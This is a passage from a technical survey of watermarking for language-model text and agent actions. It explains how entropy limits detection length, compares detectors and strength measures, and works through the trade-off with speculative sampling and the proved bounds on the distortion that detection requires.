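The steady source produces a rare token about once in a thousand, but that token is strong evidence of the watermark. A token of probability 0.001 needs a score U of about 0.999 to be picked, and unwatermarked text would produce a score that high by chance only once in a thousand tokens. A coin flip between two equally likely tokens is much weaker evidence, because the winner's score averages only 2/3. Detection therefore requires several coin flips, and each comes with about 87 predictable tokens whose scores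 are noise. A detector that is given the positions of the coin flips can ignore the other tokens.

The sources also differ in their exact token counts. As shown above, no distortion-free watermark can reach error rates of 1% on the steady source with fewer than 3,910 tokens. Seven coin flips, which take about 614 tokens if they come at regular intervals, give 128 equally likely texts. As in the example of the hundred replies, a key can select one of these texts and the detector can flag only that one, which gives α = 1/128 and no misses. This detector must know the model, but the 3,910-token minimum also applies to detectors that know the model.

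Lattimore's detector makes better use of rare tokens by summing 1/√(1 − U) instead of ln(1/(1 − U)), with a cap that stops any single token from dominating the sum. For U = 0.999, the logarithm is 6.9 and the inverse square root is 32. On the steady source, rare tokens therefore raise the average by roughly 0.001 × 32, or 0.03 per token, compared with 0.007 for Aaronson's sum. Over T tokens, the total signal of 0.03T stands out from noise of order √T after about 1/0.03² ≈ 1,000 tokens, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Lattimore also argues that a sum can't in general achieve this if very high values are exponentially rare in unwatermarked text. The argument applies to both Aaronson's sum and SynthID's average.

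### How close the new detector comes to the best possible

The detection length of the new method depends on

R(p) = Σ √(p(x)·(1 − p(x))).

Lattimore proves that the detector misses the watermark with probability at most 2η once the total of R over the text exceeds a constant times √(T·ln T·ln(1/η)). For tokens with probabilities below ln(1/η)/T, the theorem replaces the square root with a smaller term, because tokens that rare may never appear. The next-token distributions can vary by position and depend on the preceding text, but the scores must be fresh and independent. The constant in the proof is 1,920, far too large for estimating how many tokens a real detector needs.

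The lower bound matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors. It applies to every watermark that preserves p at each token and uses fresh randomness for each token, provided that the detector doesn't know the model. It also requires the next-token distributions to be independent draws from one fixed population of distributions, and that population to be symmetric, meaning that relabelling the vocabulary doesn't change it. This symmetry represents the detector's ignorance of the model by making every word equally common overall.

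Natural language has neither property. Predictable tokens come in runs, as in a quotation or a line of code, and "the" is far more common than "thee". Lattimore reports that in brief tests the new detector did better than Aaronson's on artificial examples such as the steady source, but slightly worse on real language. He suspects that the extra logarithm or the constants caused the worse result. For the coin-flip source, that logarithm makes even the theoretical guarantee worse than Aaronson's. A provider could run both detectors and split the allowed false positive rate between them.

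### Spike entropy, the Gini index and min-entropy

Other theorems measure choice in ways that suit other watermarks. For the red-green list, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define the spike entropy of p as

S(p, z) = Σ p(x) / (1 + z·p(x)),

where z = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1)/(1 + (e^δ − 1)γ). With γ = 1/2 and δ = 2, z is 0.76. Spike entropy is then 0.57 when one token is certain and approaches 1 when the probability is spread over many tokens. If a text's average spike entropy is at least S*, the expected number of green tokens is at least

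T·S*·γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ),

or 0.88·T·S* at these settings. A certain token gives 0.88 × 0.57 = 0.5, the same share of green tokens as chance. The theorem requires a truly random green list at each position, but it allows the entropy to vary.

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment with OPT-1.3B, the average spike entropy was 0.807. For that value, the theorem gives a lower bound of 142.2 green tokens out of 200, and the texts contained 159.5 on average. For a text with an expected count of 159.5, a normal approximation gives a miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The actual miss rate was 1.6%, because the texts varied in spike entropy. When the researchers left out the quarter with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all 375 remaining texts. The average spike entropy of a set of texts is therefore not enough to predict how many the detector will miss.

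Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models*, use the Gini index, Σ p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is the probability that two independent draws from p differ. Their sampler, STA-1, draws a token from p and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the sampler draws once more and keeps whatever comes. If G is the green tokens' total probability, the output is green with probability G + (1 − G)G. When each token is independently green with probability γ, the average over colourings is

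γ + γ(1 − γ)·Gini(p).

The Gini index therefore gives exactly the increase in the expected share of green tokens, and Mao and colleagues prove that the increase is at least this large when green lists have a fixed size. Their bound on the miss rate also requires a large enough green list (γ ≥ 1/2 is sufficient) and an average Gini index above z/√(γ(1 − γ)T), where z is the detector's threshold in standard deviations. For T = 200 tokens, γ = 1/2, z = 2.5 and a Gini index of 0.6, the bound is 23%, while a normal approximation gives a miss rate of about 3%.

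Min-entropy is −ln of the probability of the most likely outcome. Huang and colleagues apply it to whole texts to measure how much worse detection gets without access to the model. If no text has a probability above κ, the share of watermarked texts missed by the best model-free detector is higher than that of a detector with access to the model by at most about (1 − α)^(1/κ), where α is the false-positive rate. With α = 1%, that is 37 percentage points for κ = 1% but only 0.004 for κ = 0.1%. Lack of access to the model therefore matters little once texts are long enough that no single version is likely.

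These measures give conflicting results for the two sources. The table shows the average per token. For spike entropy, the value for a token with probability 1 is subtracted first.

| Measure | Steady source | Coin-flip source |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| Spike entropy above its minimum (γ = 1/2, δ = 2) | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |
| Gini index | 0.0020 | 0.0057 |
| Min-entropy | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |
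| Sum of square roots, R | 0.063 | 0.011 |

The steady source is easier to detect according to R, but the coin-flip source is easier according to the spike entropy and the Gini index. These measures differ because a rare token gives the Gumbel detector very strong evidence but counts as only one more green token for a red-green detector. Min-entropy also indicates that the coin-flip source is easier to detect, which agrees with the exact minimum lengths for detectors that have access to the model. A measure of detectability therefore has to match both the watermark and the information the detector has.

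The length needed for detection can depend strongly on the watermark's design. A recent watermark called textGrain preserves p on average but limits how much entropy the key may remove at each token, so replies to the same prompt can still vary. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, measure predictability by 1 − max p, the probability of anything other than the most likely token. As this probability falls, the required length grows as 1/(1 − max p) for the Gumbel scheme but as 1/(1 − max p)² for textGrain. On the steady source, that means 1,000 tokens for the Gumbel scheme and a million for textGrain, again before constants. If editing leaves only a share f of the tokens watermarked, both lengths also grow as 1/f².

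Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the difference to the fact that textGrain arranges its scores in a fixed number m of columns. Under its formula, no key can make a token more than m times as likely as it was under p, while the Gumbel scheme can raise a token's probability from 0.001 to 1. They also construct another distortion-free watermark that removes the same amount of entropy and is detectable where textGrain is not, so the limit on entropy does not explain the difference.

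### Giving uncertain tokens more weight

Detectors can also use entropy directly, by giving more weight to tokens where the model had more choice. Suppose a text generated with the Gumbel scheme has 200 tokens, of which 100 were certain and 100 were fair coin flips. Each coin flip raises Aaronson's sum by 0.5 on average, so the signal is 50 and the noise is √200 ≈ 14, a ratio of 3.5. Ignoring the certain tokens keeps the signal at 50 but reduces the noise to 10, for a ratio of 5.

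Weighting the scores preserves the guarantee on false positives. The weights depend only on the text, and in unwatermarked text the scores are independent of the text, so the detector can compute the right threshold for any set of weights. The detector needs a model to estimate the entropies, but it doesn't have to be the one that generated the text.

*TextSeal* multiplies each token's contribution by 0.1 + 0.9·(H − H_min)/(H_max − H_min), where H is the token's entropy and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in the text. Even a token the model was certain of keeps a weight of 0.1. The researchers tested three versions on text from Qwen3.5-27B.

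| Source of the entropies | Median p-value | Time per token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all tokens equal | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 ms | 0 |
| Compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| The original model | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

The small model achieved about 40% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, with less than 3% of the memory. On a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages, the weighted detector's false positive rate did not exceed the nominal rate.

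Results on code are less consistent. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, used red-green watermarks with StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model. *CATMark* (2025) describes the usual weighting for such watermarks, which counts each green token in proportion to its entropy. Gu and colleagues' detection rates at a false positive rate below 5% were as follows.

| Detector | HumanEval | MBPP |
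|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 65.2% | 71.8% |
| Weighted, original model | 78.0% | 67.8% |
| Weighted, 3 billion parameters | 77.8% | 60.2% |
| Weighted, 1 billion parameters | 74.5% | 56.7% |

Weighting seems to improve detection on HumanEval and worsen it on MBPP, but the watermarks being compared were probably not equally strong. Weighting changes only the detector, so it can't affect whether programs work, yet on MBPP 29.3% of the programs passed in the weighted condition and 24.2% in the unweighted one. A weaker watermark in the weighted condition would explain both the higher pass rate and the lower detection rate. The weighted rows are easier to compare with each other. Among them, a poorer estimate of the entropy lowers detection only slightly on HumanEval but by 11 points on MBPP.

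A cruder method is to drop predictable tokens altogether. Fernandez and colleagues tried it on watermarked rewrites of Dickens by Llama-3.2-3B. For most watermarks, most settings had no entropy threshold that improved detection by more than 5% on at least half of the texts, and the gains never exceeded 20%. Every threshold made detection worse for WaterMax, which selects whole sentences with high scores, so even predictable tokens can be evidence of the watermark. Novels probably also contain fewer near-certain tokens than a modern chat model's answers, so there is less noise to remove.

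*TTMark* (2026) chooses two tokens at a time during generation. It assumes that at low entropy, the expected signal from each choice, measured in standard deviations, is proportional to the entropy of that choice. A pair has about twice the entropy of one token, and there are half as many pairs, so the total signal in standard deviations is √2 times as large. The same evidence would then require half as much text, but the model must evaluate possible continuations of several candidate tokens before choosing a pair.

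### Agents that make only a few choices

An AI agent makes far fewer decisions than a text has tokens. Gao and colleagues apply the Gumbel rule to an agent's choice of actions, such as which tool to call. The aim is to let a developer recognise its agent from the log of actions even if a reseller has edited the log. They tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on ToolBench, where a task involves about 1.4 real choices between tools, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household where a task takes 23 to 25 steps.

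On ToolBench, the summed scores were 4.5 standard deviations above the level expected without a watermark when pooled over groups of mostly 20 tasks. On ALFWorld, they were 94 and 103 standard deviations above it when pooled over about 140 tasks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 87–94% of single ALFWorld tasks, but a single ToolBench task was not enough to detect it.

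The theorem explains why watermarks are hard to detect in short or predictable tasks, but ALFWorld was not a difficult case. The result was 94 standard deviations over about 3,200 decisions, so each decision raised the score by about 1.7 on average. Since the increase can't exceed the entropy, the agent's choices must have averaged at least 1.7 nats of entropy, equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely actions. Some of this entropy may have arisen because the method treated all available actions as equally likely whenever the agent didn't supply probabilities. The scores were also not quite as independent as the theory assumes. With the wrong key, the ALFWorld logs should have scored near zero, but they scored −4.5 and −2.4. An error in this direction makes false positives rarer.

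The *TRACE* watermark had little effect on how often the agent succeeded. In familiar ALFWorld environments, the success rate was 82.4% without a watermark, 83.6% with *TRACE* and 74.3% with a red-green list applied to actions. In unfamiliar ones, the rates were 81.3%, 81.1% and 78.1%. On ToolBench, all three rates were between 76% and 78%.

*TRACE* has a second signal that doesn't depend on entropy. It adds a redundant record to the log after about half of the steps, which are selected by the key. This works even if the agent has no choice of action, and on ToolBench it was enough to recognise every group of ten tasks at a false positive rate of 1%. It doesn't change the agent's decisions, but it adds 11 or 12 records to the log per ALFWorld task.

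### Why entropy says nothing about quality

Entropy measures how much watermark signal a text can carry. It is a property of the model's output distribution p before any watermark is applied, so it does not measure quality or how much a watermark changes the output.

Mao and colleagues give an example with p = (0.8, 0.2). LLaMA-2-7B gives "dog" a probability above 0.8 after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the second option stands for every wrong word. One watermark always produces "dog" under 80% of keys and always produces a wrong word under the other 20%. Another changes the probabilities to (0.9, 0.1) under half of the keys and to (0.7, 0.3) under the other half. Both preserve p on average, and the entropy of p is 0.50 nats. Under an unlucky key, the first watermark always gets the word wrong, while the second gets it wrong at most 30% of the time under any key. The mutual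 information between token and key, which is the watermark strength of a distortion-free scheme, is 0.50 nats for the first, equal to the full entropy, and 0.03 nats for the second.

Raising the temperature increases entropy and so makes a distortion-free watermark easier to detect. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the Gumbel scheme needed 890 tokens for detection at a temperature of 0.3 and 93 at a temperature of 1. But a higher temperature also makes improbable tokens more common, including wrong ones, so the text can get worse.

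## Watermark strength: the setting, the signal and the cost in speed

Entropy limits how much signal a text can carry, but a watermark may use only part of that capacity. Papers describe how much it uses as the watermark's "strength", but they use the word in two ways. In *MorphMark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), strength is a number that the operator sets, such as the red-green bias δ, and "effectiveness" is how well detection works. For He and colleagues, strength is the signal itself. The difference matters because the same setting can make a watermark detectable after 28 tokens or only after several thousand.

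### The same δ on two kinds of text

Take a red-green list with γ = 1/2 and δ = 2, at a position where the green tokens have half of the probability. The bias multiplies their weight by e² ≈ 7.39, so the sampler picks a green token with probability 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88. The detector expresses the excess of green tokens in standard deviations, as the z-score

z = (number of green tokens − T/2) / √(T/4).

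If every position is like this one, z averages about 0.76·√T and reaches 4 after about 28 tokens.

In more predictable text, each choice is between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the key makes one of them green at random. If the common token is green, its probability rises only from 0.99 to 0.9986. If the rare token is green, its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.069. The green rate averages 0.534, so z grows as 0.068·√T and the detector needs about 3,450 tokens.

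The KL divergence also varies. The watermark multiplies all green probabilities by one factor and all red ones by another, so the divergence depends only on δ and on the green tokens' total probability before and after the bias. Writing these totals as G and G′,

KL(q_k‖p) = δ·G′ − ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)G).

For δ = 2, this gives:

| Green probability before, G | Green probability after, G′ | KL(q_k‖p) in nats |
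|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.006 |

On the predictable text, the divergence averages 0.041 nats per token over the two colourings, an eighth of the 0.33 nats for the even choice. The smaller divergence may still do more harm. If the token with probability 0.01 is a mistake, the watermark raises the average rate of mistakes from 1% to 3.5%, whereas moving probability between "big" and "large" in an even choice doesn't harm the reader. Detection at z = 4 also requires more total divergence on the predictable text, about 143 nats compared with 9 nats for the even choices.

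We can therefore infer little about either detection or harm from knowing that δ = 2. Wang and colleagues instead adapt the bias to G at every token, making it larger where the green tokens already have much of the probability. They tested this on OPT-1.3B, using a program to replace 30% of the words in each text with synonyms. At a false positive rate of 1%, one version detected 96.0% of the altered texts, compared with 80.5% for a fixed bias, and had slightly lower perplexity.

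### Strength as divergence under a key

He et al. define the strength of a distortion-free watermark as its per-key distortion, KL(q_k‖p), averaged over keys. For these watermarks, the average equals the mutual information between the token and its scores.

The definition of watermark strength, D, comes from the most powerful test a detector could run, which compares the probability of each token x with the watermark, q_k(x), and without it, p(x). Multiplying the ratios q_k(x)/p(x) over the whole text gives the likelihood ratio. In watermarked text, its logarithm grows by D per token on average, so after T tokens the ratio is roughly e^(DT). In unwatermarked text that follows p, the average ratio for each token is Σ p(x)·q_k(x)/p(x) = 1, so the likelihood ratio also has mean 1. A non-negative quantity with mean 1 reaches L with probability at most 1/L, so the p-value is at most about e^(−DT).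 He et al. prove that, for long texts, the p-value falls at exactly this rate. Reaching a p-value of α therefore takes about ln(1/α)/D tokens.

The proof assumes that the logarithm of each ratio is bounded, which excludes samplers that give some tokens probability zero, but one can check the result directly for the Gumbel scheme. If every token is a fair coin flip, D is ln 2, and the formula gives 13.8/0.69 ≈ 20 tokens for a p-value of one in a million. Unwatermarked text agrees with the scores at all 20 flips with probability 2⁻²⁰, which is also about one in a million.

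Strength is thus the entropy that the key removes, H(p) minus the mean of H(q_k) over keys. As in the proof of the minimum length, it can't exceed H(p). It reaches H(p) only if the scores determine the token under every key, as they do in the Gumbel scheme. As the number of tournament rounds grows, SynthID's strength also approaches H(p), but in a simulation with ten tokens, He and colleagues found that 30 rounds still gave less strength than the Gumbel scheme.

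Some newer schemes have a setting directly linked to this quantity. textGrain's setting is the fraction of each token's entropy that the key removes. *TextSeal2* converts the Gumbel scores to normally distributed numbers and mixes them with fresh noise. Its setting ρ is the correlation between the keyed numbers and the mixture, so ρ = 0 gives ordinary sampling and ρ = 1 gives the Gumbel scheme. The Meta researchers prove that the entropy removed from a token rises steadily with ρ. A fixed fraction still gives different signals on different texts, because half of the entropy is 0.31 nats for p = (0.7, 0.3) but only 0.03 nats for p = (0.99, 0.01).

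### Detectors that don't know the model

This definition of watermark strength assumes a detector that knows p at every position. For the red-green list on the predictable text, the formula implies that such a detector would need about 250 tokens instead of 3,450 to reach the false positive rate of a z-score of 4, because it would give a rare green token far more weight than a common one. However, this holds only if unwatermarked text follows p. About half of the divergence arises because the watermark makes rare tokens more common on average over keys, and a person with an unusual vocabulary could produce the same effect.

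In the Gumbel scheme with p = (0.7, 0.3), strength is 0.61 nats per token. A detector that uses only the chosen token's score V is limited by the divergence between V's distribution in watermarked text and its uniform distribution in unwatermarked text. That divergence is 0.13 nats per token, so the detector needs at best nearly five times as much text as one that uses the full 0.61 nats.

The test with full knowledge would also be fragile. Li and colleagues show that when the scores determine every token, the likelihood ratio is the product of 1/p(x) over the text if every token is the one the scores pick, and zero otherwise. Changing one word could therefore reduce the ratio to zero, whereas it would barely change a sum of scores.

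Their own measure, which appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025, describes what a model-free detector can guarantee. The detector adds up h(V) over the text, for some function h. It keeps α fixed, and the question is how fast the miss rate β falls as the text gets longer. For long texts, the threshold per token is close to μ, the mean of h(V) without a watermark. A miss therefore requires the sum over watermarked text to fall to about Tμ. By the same inequality as before, for any θ ≥ 0 the probability of this is at most about

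(e^(θμ) × mean of e^(−θh(V)))^T,

where the mean is over watermarked tokens. Choosing the θ that makes the bound smallest gives an exponential rate.

The rate depends on p, which the detector doesn't know. Li and colleagues therefore assume the least favourable p among all distributions whose most likely token has probability at most 1 − Δ. The rate for that p is the efficiency R of the function h, and the miss rate falls roughly as e^(−RT) or faster. Without such a limit on p, the worst case would be a token with probability 1, and R would be zero.

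For Δ below 1/2, the hardest distribution in this class is (1 − Δ, Δ). The best h is the logarithm of the density that V then has in watermarked text:

h(V) = ln(V^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + V^((1−Δ)/Δ)).

With Δ = 0.3, R is about 0.156, so each extra token cuts the worst-case miss rate by about 14%. R is not directly comparable with the 0.13 nats above, which determines how fast the p-value falls.

Aaronson's sum of ln(1/(1 − V)) is less efficient than this optimum. It is more efficient than another simple choice, the sum of ln V, when Δ is between 0.001 and about 0.18, and less efficient when Δ is larger. Aaronson's sum is the better of the two for most real text. Li and colleagues recorded 4,997 next-token distributions from GPT-3.5-Turbo and found that the most likely token had a probability above 0.82 in 57% of them. The guarantee also depends heavily on Δ. With Δ = 0.01, about 70% of the positions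 in the same data satisfied the limit, so a guarantee based on those positions alone has only 70% of the rate.

Lattimore questions whether a detector designed for the hardest distribution is also close to the best for a particular text. Lattimore's detector adapts to the distributions in the text and doesn't require the operator to choose Δ. But Li and colleagues' result is exact for the worst case, not just up to logarithmic factors.

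### Speculative sampling

A watermark can also make a model slower. Generating each token ordinarily takes a full pass through the network. Speculative sampling reduces the number of passes through the large target model by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the target model checks together in one pass.

Let s be the draft model's distribution and p the target model's. The sampler accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/s(x)). After a rejection, it discards the later proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens with p(x) > s(x), each with probability proportional to p(x) − s(x). If it accepts every proposal, it draws one more token from the target model.

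With p = (0.7, 0.3) and s = (0.9, 0.1), the draft model proposes the first token 90% of the time, and the sampler accepts it with probability 7/9. That yields the first token 70% of the time. The second token comes from an accepted proposal 10% of the time and replaces a rejected one 20% of the time, for a total of 30%. The output therefore follows p exactly. The acceptance rate is

Σ min(p(x), s(x)) = 1 − (total variation distance between p and s),

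or 80% here. No method that preserves p can accept more. If the sampler accepts each of four proposals with this probability, a pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average.

### The impossibility theorem

A watermark makes speculative sampling harder because the key changes the distributions of both the draft model and the target model. The two models can be close on average over keys and still choose different tokens under most keys. *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models* (Hu and Huang, 2024) proved that a sampler can't always keep both the full watermark and the highest acceptance rate.

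An example with three tokens, A, B and C, shows the conflict. One distribution is an even choice between A and B, another between A and C, and a third between B and C. Any two of these distributions share one token, so if the draft model has one distribution and the target model has another, ordinary speculative sampling accepts half of the proposals.

When the key determines each choice, both models have to use the same watermark, or they would sometimes disagree even when their distributions were identical. Under any one key, at most one of the three pairs can agree. For instance, if the first two choices are both A, the third is B or C and matches neither. The three acceptance rates therefore add up to at most 1, but keeping full speed would require 1.5. In the Gumbel scheme each rate is 1/3, because A is chosen both times it is an option only if it has the highest score of the three tokens.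 A sampler that leaves some randomness under each key can bring the total above 1, but the total reaches 1.5 only if the key has no effect on these choices.

Hu and Huang offer two compromises. The first compares the two models' watermarked distributions, which keeps the watermark but accepts fewer draft tokens. The second watermarks the draft tokens and then applies the ordinary acceptance rule. This keeps the speed, but the tokens that replace rejected ones are sampled with fresh randomness and carry no watermark.

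### A different definition of strength

The theorem uses an all-or-nothing definition of preserving watermark strength. As He and colleagues describe it, a sampler preserves strength only if, for every pair of models and every key, its output has exactly the distribution that the chosen watermark would have produced. Any deviation counts as a loss of strength, even if the output depends on the key just as strongly.

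A sampler can reach both the maximum acceptance rate and the maximum mutual information even when the watermark is lost under Hu and Huang's definition. Suppose the target model chooses evenly between tokens A and B, the draft model chooses evenly between A and C, and only the draft carries a Gumbel watermark. The ordinary rule always accepts A and always replaces C with B, so the output is A if A has a higher score than C, and B otherwise. The sampler accepts half of the proposals, which is the maximum. The key completely determines the output, so the mutual information is ln 2, also the maximum. The watermark is lost because the original scheme would have compared the scores of A and B.

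The definition does reflect something that matters for detection. In this example, B appears because C had a high score, and B's own score is no higher than chance. A model-free detector that adds up the token scores would therefore get half the usual signal and require about four times as much text. Only a detector with access to both models would find the full signal that mutual information measures.

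In most cases, the acceptance rule leaves some randomness too. With p = (0.7, 0.3) and s = (0.9, 0.1), the sampler accepts the first token with probability only 7/9 when the draft model proposes it, so the proposal doesn't determine the output. This random decision reduces the strength from 0.61 nats to 0.13.

He and colleagues remove it by deriving the acceptance decision from the key as well. The key supplies three independent pseudorandom inputs: one set of scores for draft tokens, another for replacements and extra tokens, and a number u between 0 and 1. The sampler accepts the proposal x if u is below min(1, p(x)/s(x)). Averaged over keys, this is the same as ordinary speculative sampling, so the output follows p and the acceptance rate is the highest possible. But if the watermark determines each token from its scores, the key fixes every step, so the output has no entropy once the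 key is known, and the strength is H(p).

Hu and Huang's theorem still holds. The new method's tokens are not the ones the original watermark would have produced, so by Hu and Huang's definition it does not preserve the watermark. He et al. avoid the impossibility result by requiring only that the output depend on the key as strongly as before.

### Detection and speed in practice

Detection can be difficult even at maximum mutual information, because each token has two possible scores, one from the draft's set and one from the target's, and the text doesn't show which was used to choose it. Dathathri and colleagues' detector for SynthID combines the two scores according to how often the sampler usually accepts a proposal, which weakens the signal. The detector designed by He and colleagues recomputes u instead. A low u makes acceptance more likely, so for the Gumbel scheme the detector uses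 the draft score if u is below a fixed threshold and the target score otherwise. They set the threshold using 1,000 training texts. For SynthID, they trained a small neural network to choose between the scores.

The tests of both schemes used questions from ELI5 and web text, with Llama-7B and Gemma-7B as the target models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught more watermarked texts of the same length when it was given u. It still did somewhat worse than an ideal detector that always had the right score, but the gap was small by 200 tokens.

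The next table gives the speed results on ELI5 when the draft model proposed two tokens at a time.

| Sampler | Llama: tokens per pass | Llama: ms per token | Gemma: tokens per pass | Gemma: ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, no draft model | 1 | 22.1 | 1 | 29.2 |
| Gumbel, speculative | 1.77 | 17.0 | 2.36 | 26.0 |
| SynthID, no draft model | 1 | 44.9 | 1 | 41.3 |
| SynthID, speculative | 1.76 | 37.2 | 2.38 | 38.1 |
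| No watermark, speculative | 1.77 | 15.0 | 2.38 | 22.7 |

"Full efficiency" here means only that the watermark causes no extra rejections. The watermarked samplers produced as many tokens per pass as the unwatermarked one, as the theorem predicts, but they took longer to run. The Gumbel scheme was about 14% slower than unwatermarked speculative sampling, and SynthID took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. Computing and applying the scores takes time that the acceptance rate doesn't measure. He et al. also mention the time spent checking tokens and switching between models on one processor. A production system could probably reduce these delays.

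### One set of scores, or several drafts

*TextSeal2* uses the same set of scores for the draft token and its replacement, which avoids the choice between two scores. It treats the Gumbel rule as a race in which each token covers a distance of −ln U at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish wins. When the draft model's race ends, the losing tokens' remaining distances are distributed like those in a fresh race, so the sampler can run a second race over them to decide which proposals to keep and which token to emit next. A token with a high original score has less distance left, so replacements also tend to have high scores that the detector can recognise.

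The Meta researchers tested it on Qwen3.5-9B, with a 0.8-billion-parameter draft model that proposed eight tokens at a time. Replacements made up about a third of the text in their experiments. They adjusted the schemes so that their answers were equally varied, then measured how many 200-token answers the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Watermark | Detected, ordinary sampling | Detected, speculative sampling |
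|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 89% | 50% |
| *TextSeal* | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| *TextSeal2* | 91% | 89% |

None of these schemes reduced the number of tokens per round. textGrain also has its own speculative method, which compares the watermarked distributions of the two models. This method raised textGrain's detection rate to 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round, the kind of trade-off Hu and Huang describe. The comparison doesn't include He and colleagues' method, so it can't show which of the two remedies gives better detection.

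Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes*, keep Hu and Huang's strict requirement and try to increase speed by drafting several continuations at once. The target model's own watermarked sampler selects every emitted token, and the draft model affects only how many tokens each round produces. The detector therefore needs one score per token and no information about which proposals the sampler accepted. With a single draft, the method accepts fewer proposals than ordinary speculative sampling, as the theorem requires. Additional drafts give the target model's choice more chances to match a proposal. In the paper's tests, they raised the number of tokens per round without weakening the watermark, but the large model had more continuations to check. Liu and colleagues note that the theorem still applies for any fixed number of drafts.

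## How much distortion detection requires: the proved bounds

A detectable watermark has to change the output distribution under at least some keys. Two recent theorems give the smallest change needed, but they define distortion differently. *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (Hengzhi He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the distortion under each key, and under its theorem every reliable watermark distorts the output considerably. Haiyun He and colleagues (2026) measure distortion on the output distribution averaged over keys, and bound the miss rate for a given level of distortion. Their theorem often allows perfect detection with no distortion by this measure.

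### The minimum under one key

For a fixed key k, let S be the set of texts that the detector flags. Without the watermark, the model writes a text in S with probability p(S), which must be at most α. With the watermark, it does so with probability q_k(S), which must be at least 1 − β.

The KL divergence of q_k from p is the sum of two parts. One comes from the change in the total probability of S, and the other from any rearrangement of probability among the texts inside S or among those outside it. The second part can't be negative, so

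KL(q_k‖p) ≥ q_k(S)·ln(q_k(S)/p(S)) + (1 − q_k(S))·ln((1 − q_k(S))/(1 − p(S))).

This is an instance of a general rule that processing data cannot increase KL divergence. Here the processing reduces a whole text to a yes or a no. The right-hand side grows as p(S) and q_k(S) move apart, so it is smallest when they are as close as the requirements allow, at α and 1 − β. That gives the theorem, which holds whenever α ≤ 1 − β:

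KL(q_k‖p) ≥ (1 − β)·ln((1 − β)/α) + β·ln(β/(1 − α)).

At α = 1% and β = 5%, the two terms are 4.33 and −0.15, so the minimum is 4.18 nats. An earlier bound by Cai and colleagues gives only 2.15 nats at the same error rates. If α and β are averages over many keys, the same formula bounds the average KL(q_k‖p). The table shows the minimum in nats per text for other error rates.

| False positive rate | β = 50% | β = 5% | β = 0 |
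|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61 | 4.18 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 6.36 | 6.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.21 | 12.93 | 13.82 |

The minimum total distortion does not grow with the length of the text, so the minimum per token shrinks. At α = 1% and β = 5%, it is 0.021 nats per token over 200 tokens and 0.004 over 1,000. Existing schemes distort the text more than they need to. In the earlier red-green example with δ = 2, 28 even choices brought the average z-score to 4. A detection threshold of 4 then gives an α of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a miss rate of about 50%. The distortion was 9 nats, twice the minimum of 4.5 for those error rates.

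The proof works for every f-divergence, a family of distances of the form Σ p(x)·f(q_k(x)/p(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The minimum is then

α·f((1 − β)/α) + (1 − α)·f(β/(1 − α)).

Setting f(t) = t·ln t gives the KL bound. Setting f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation distance, with a minimum of 1 − α − β, or 0.94 in the example. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, with a minimum of (1 − α − β)²/(α(1 − α)), or about 89.

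A total variation distance of 0.94 is close to the maximum of 1. It comes from the difference in how often the detector flags text, which is 1% of the time under p and 95% under q_k. A reader without the key can't tell whether the detector would flag a text, and being flagged need not have anything to do with quality.

### Samplers that reach the minimum

To reach the bound, a sampler must multiply the probability of every text in the flagged set S by (1 − β)/α, which is 95 in the example, and that of every other text by β/(1 − α), or about 0.05. Relative probabilities within each group therefore stay the same. If S is a random hundredth of a huge number of good replies, the flagged replies are on average as good as the rest.

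Hengzhi He and colleagues give a simple way to do this without access to the model's probabilities. The sampler draws a complete text from the original model and runs the detector on it. If the detector flags the text, the sampler returns it. If not, the sampler returns it with probability 1 in 1,881 and otherwise draws a new text. The sampler returns any given draw with probability α/(1 − β), so it needs 95 draws per returned text on average, and more than 280 for about one text in twenty. At α = 10⁻⁶, the average is 950,000 draws.

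Alternatively, reinforcement learning could train the model to produce the optimal distribution directly. The reward is ln 1,881 ≈ 7.5 for a flagged text and zero for any other, minus a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the original model. The paper proves that only the optimal distribution maximises this objective. Training would require the extra computation once per key instead of for every reply, but a real training run might not reach the maximum.

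The paper tests both methods on a table of survey answers, the National Poll on Healthy Aging, with each row standing in for a text. The original distribution gives every row the same probability. To make a detector, the researchers labelled half of the rows at random and trained a classifier to recognise them. Both methods came close to the theoretical minimum. This confirms that they work when a program can list every possible output, which is infeasible for a language model.

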